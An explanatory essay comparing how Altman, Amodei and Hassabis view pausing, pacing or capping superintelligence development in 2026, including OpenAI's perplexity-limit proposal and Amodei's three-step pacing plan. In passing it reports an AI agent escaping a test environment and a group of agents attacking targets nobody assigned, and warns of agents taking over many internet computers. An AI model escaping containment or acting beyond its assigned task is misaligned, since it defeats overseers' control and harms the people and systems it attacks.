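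In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that AI companies would agree not to cross until researchers reached specific milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. He warned that AI might start to speed up its own development as early as 2027. Altman called the proposal OpenAI's most important publication in some time, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家提议限制AI模型开发，警告AI最快2027年自我加速* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report.

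Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every leading lab should make the same commitment (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But they have not turned against superintelligence, and in the same post they say it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

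They want to measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 20 on average (using the geometric mean), its perplexity is 20. A better model might give it a probability of 1 in 10, for a perplexity of 10. A shared limit would therefore be a minimum perplexity, and companies would agree not to train a model below it until they had the required safeguards.

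Unlike the 2025 preamble's definition of superintelligence, perplexity is something developers can predict fairly well before a training run, from the computing power and data they plan to use. However, perplexity does not compare AI with people. Developers can also make a model much better at long tasks by training it further after it has learned to predict text, and perplexity would miss much of that improvement.

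Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found it absurd that the head of a leading AI lab should worry about the pace of AI progress as if someone else were in charge. Altman and Brockman answer that cautious labs fall behind unless labs share the same rules. They point out that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from another test environment, and that the pause hurt its competitive position.

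### Dario Amodei

Amodei has changed his position more than Altman. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. He argued that models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compared studying them for alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He wrote this three years later, but it is consistent with his not signing the pause letter.

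The best evidence of Amodei's views around the time of the Superintelligence Statement is a long essay from January 2026, three months after the launch. He expected AI to be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if progress continued at the same rate. He described losing control of AI as a real risk, though not an inevitable or even probable one. But he wanted governments to intervene as little as they could, starting with limited rules and adding much stronger ones only with more evidence of imminent, concrete danger. He thought stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because other companies and authoritarian countries would carry on.

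Someone with those views was very unlikely to sign the Superintelligence Statement. Amodei also expected superintelligence soon, so he could not have assumed that a prohibition would leave Anthropic unaffected for many years.

By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence existed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had shown that AI could find serious security flaws in widely used software. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared AI models to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval. He wanted independent experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of any model that failed. He said AI might soon look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" than aircraft, in which case governments might need tougher measures. That month,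 according to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

On 12 September he went further and wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI. He gave two reasons from that summer: AI had begun to speed up development of the next generation, and the Hugging Face incident had shown that a group of agents could attack targets nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

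Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step at once, without waiting for its rivals.
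2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

He stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment.

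On 30 November, Amodei came closest to explaining why he would not support a prohibition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI could be built safely.

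All three reasons would count against signing the Superintelligence Statement, but he was writing about AI development in general, 13 months after the statement's launch. Someone could accept his reasons for continuing to build AI that helps with medical research and still want to prohibit superintelligence.

His argument about authoritarian states is also hard to reconcile with his third step. If the United States can verify that China is keeping to a speed limit, it might be able to verify a prohibition too. The best reply is probably that cheating would be more dangerous under a prohibition. A country that broke a speed limit might gain a few months on its rivals, while one that secretly broke a prohibition might be the only country with a superintelligence.

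Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic's attempt to lead the field pushes other companies to race towards superintelligence, even if it also pushes them to adopt better safety practices. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field, but believes that a leading company has more influence over how the others behave.

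Anthropic has itself postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment. Landymore reports that it will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are a real disadvantage for a company in a close race, but they are far shorter than a prohibition that could last for years.

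### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis has given the most detailed reasons for not signing the pause letter. He thought a six-month pause would not help, because only the people who signed would stop and nobody had worked out how to monitor them. In his view, a pause would have to cover the whole world, including China.

He also thought that a longer pause could make things worse. If companies stopped developing AI for ten years, chips and data centres would keep improving. When the pause ended, a programmer at home might have as much computing power as a data centre has today. Many more people could then join the race, which now has only a few leading developers who all know each other.

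This objection does not fully apply to the Superintelligence Statement. If the prohibition ended only once the first condition held, the latecomers would at least have a safe method to follow, though they might not follow it. The prohibition would also become harder to enforce every year as computing power became cheaper.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. That condition deals with his worries about China and about developers who had not signed, but not with his worry about better chips, which would be just as serious after a worldwide pause. He may have come to think the extra time would be worth it, or he may not have had his older argument about chips in mind when he answered.

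The Superintelligence Statement calls for something that would apply to everyone, so Hassabis's Davos answer makes his missing signature more puzzling than Altman's or Amodei's. He may have been willing to accept a universal pause but had no hope of getting one, or he may have wanted a pause of limited length. He has said that he expects things to go well as long as developers have enough time to do the job properly, which suggests that he wants to reach advanced AI carefully, not put it off indefinitely.

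Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026, during a restructuring that followed model delays and several high-profile departures, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (Free Press Journal) reports that he is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. His statements since then are weaker evidence of what Google DeepMind would do than those he made as chief executive.

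### What they have backed together

The three men have not all signed the same text since the extinction statement. Amodei signed Pacing the Frontier, but Altman and Hassabis probably did not. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists the best-known signatories and would surely have included them had they signed. It instead names Pachocki for OpenAI and Anca Dragan, the head of AI safety and alignment, for Google DeepMind.

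Anthropic supported the petition as a company, in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI's official position is less clear, but Altman said the company had helped shape the wording.

It was easier to support than the Superintelligence Statement because it called only for tools. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don’t want a pause". The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, with outside support. This explains how Anthropic could call for a way to pause in June while its chief executive still opposed pausing in November.

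Amodei's September essay brought the three closer to agreement. It came out a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed with Amodei, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Hassabis was a little more guarded and thought the details needed work but that the "direction is correct", as Hindustan Times reported in *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Later that month, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI, Constantin notes.

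### Whether they changed their minds about the danger

There is little evidence that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis left the 2025 statement unsigned because they had stopped believing in the danger. OpenAI was still warning about superintelligence within weeks of the statement, and Amodei published his long essay on the risks soon afterwards. Hassabis calls himself a cautious optimist but suspects that the risk is significant.

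In 2026 they changed their view of how close the danger was. Both of Amodei's reasons for slowing down date from that summer, so his September essay does not show that he would have supported a slowdown in October 2025, and his January essay suggests that he would not have.

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were clearly open to some form of slowdown in late 2026, but their positions differed in October 2025. OpenAI had suggested limiting the rate of progress in 2023, and Hassabis was open to a universal pause by January 2026. Amodei was the most sceptical of the three about slowing down, though he later became the most prominent advocate for it among them.

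### How pacing differs from prohibition

Both ideas would delay superintelligence, but they differ in what developers may do in the meantime and in who can tell them to wait.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would decide | When the limit would end or loosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence Statement | Developing superintelligence | Not specified, but the conditions depend on scientists and the public | When the two conditions hold |
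| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet, but it would create tools for slowing automated AI development | Governments, with US support for an international effort | Not specified |
| Amodei's September plan | The rate at which AI capabilities improve | Companies and democratic governments, with other governments if possible | As safety work catches up |
| OpenAI's November proposal | How capable superintelligence becomes relative to people | AI labs by agreement, although society should decide how far to go | When labs show that they have enough safeguards for the next level |

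The imaginary company from earlier wants to start a training run with a one in ten chance of producing superintelligence. Under Amodei's plan, it could go ahead once it had spent enough time on alignment and security and outside evaluators had confirmed this. Under OpenAI's proposal, it could go ahead if the model's predicted perplexity stayed within the current limit. Under the prohibition, it might have to wait until most scientists were convinced and the public agreed.

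The public has much less power under pacing than under the Superintelligence Statement. Amodei wants to give society more time to deliberate, and Altman and Brockman think society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. But neither proposal would require a company to wait for strong public buy-in, so a company could satisfy the evaluators and build superintelligence even if most people opposed it.

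By late 2026, the CEOs' position still differed from that of the 2025 signatories. OpenAI's proposal comes closest, because a limit on capability could rule out superintelligence for a time, while a speed limit would only slow progress toward it. But Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. If the first limit were below superintelligence and independent scientists had to approve the safeguards, OpenAI's proposal would do much of what the Superintelligence Statement's first condition does. If the limit were higher, companies could build superintelligence without meeting either of the statement's conditions.
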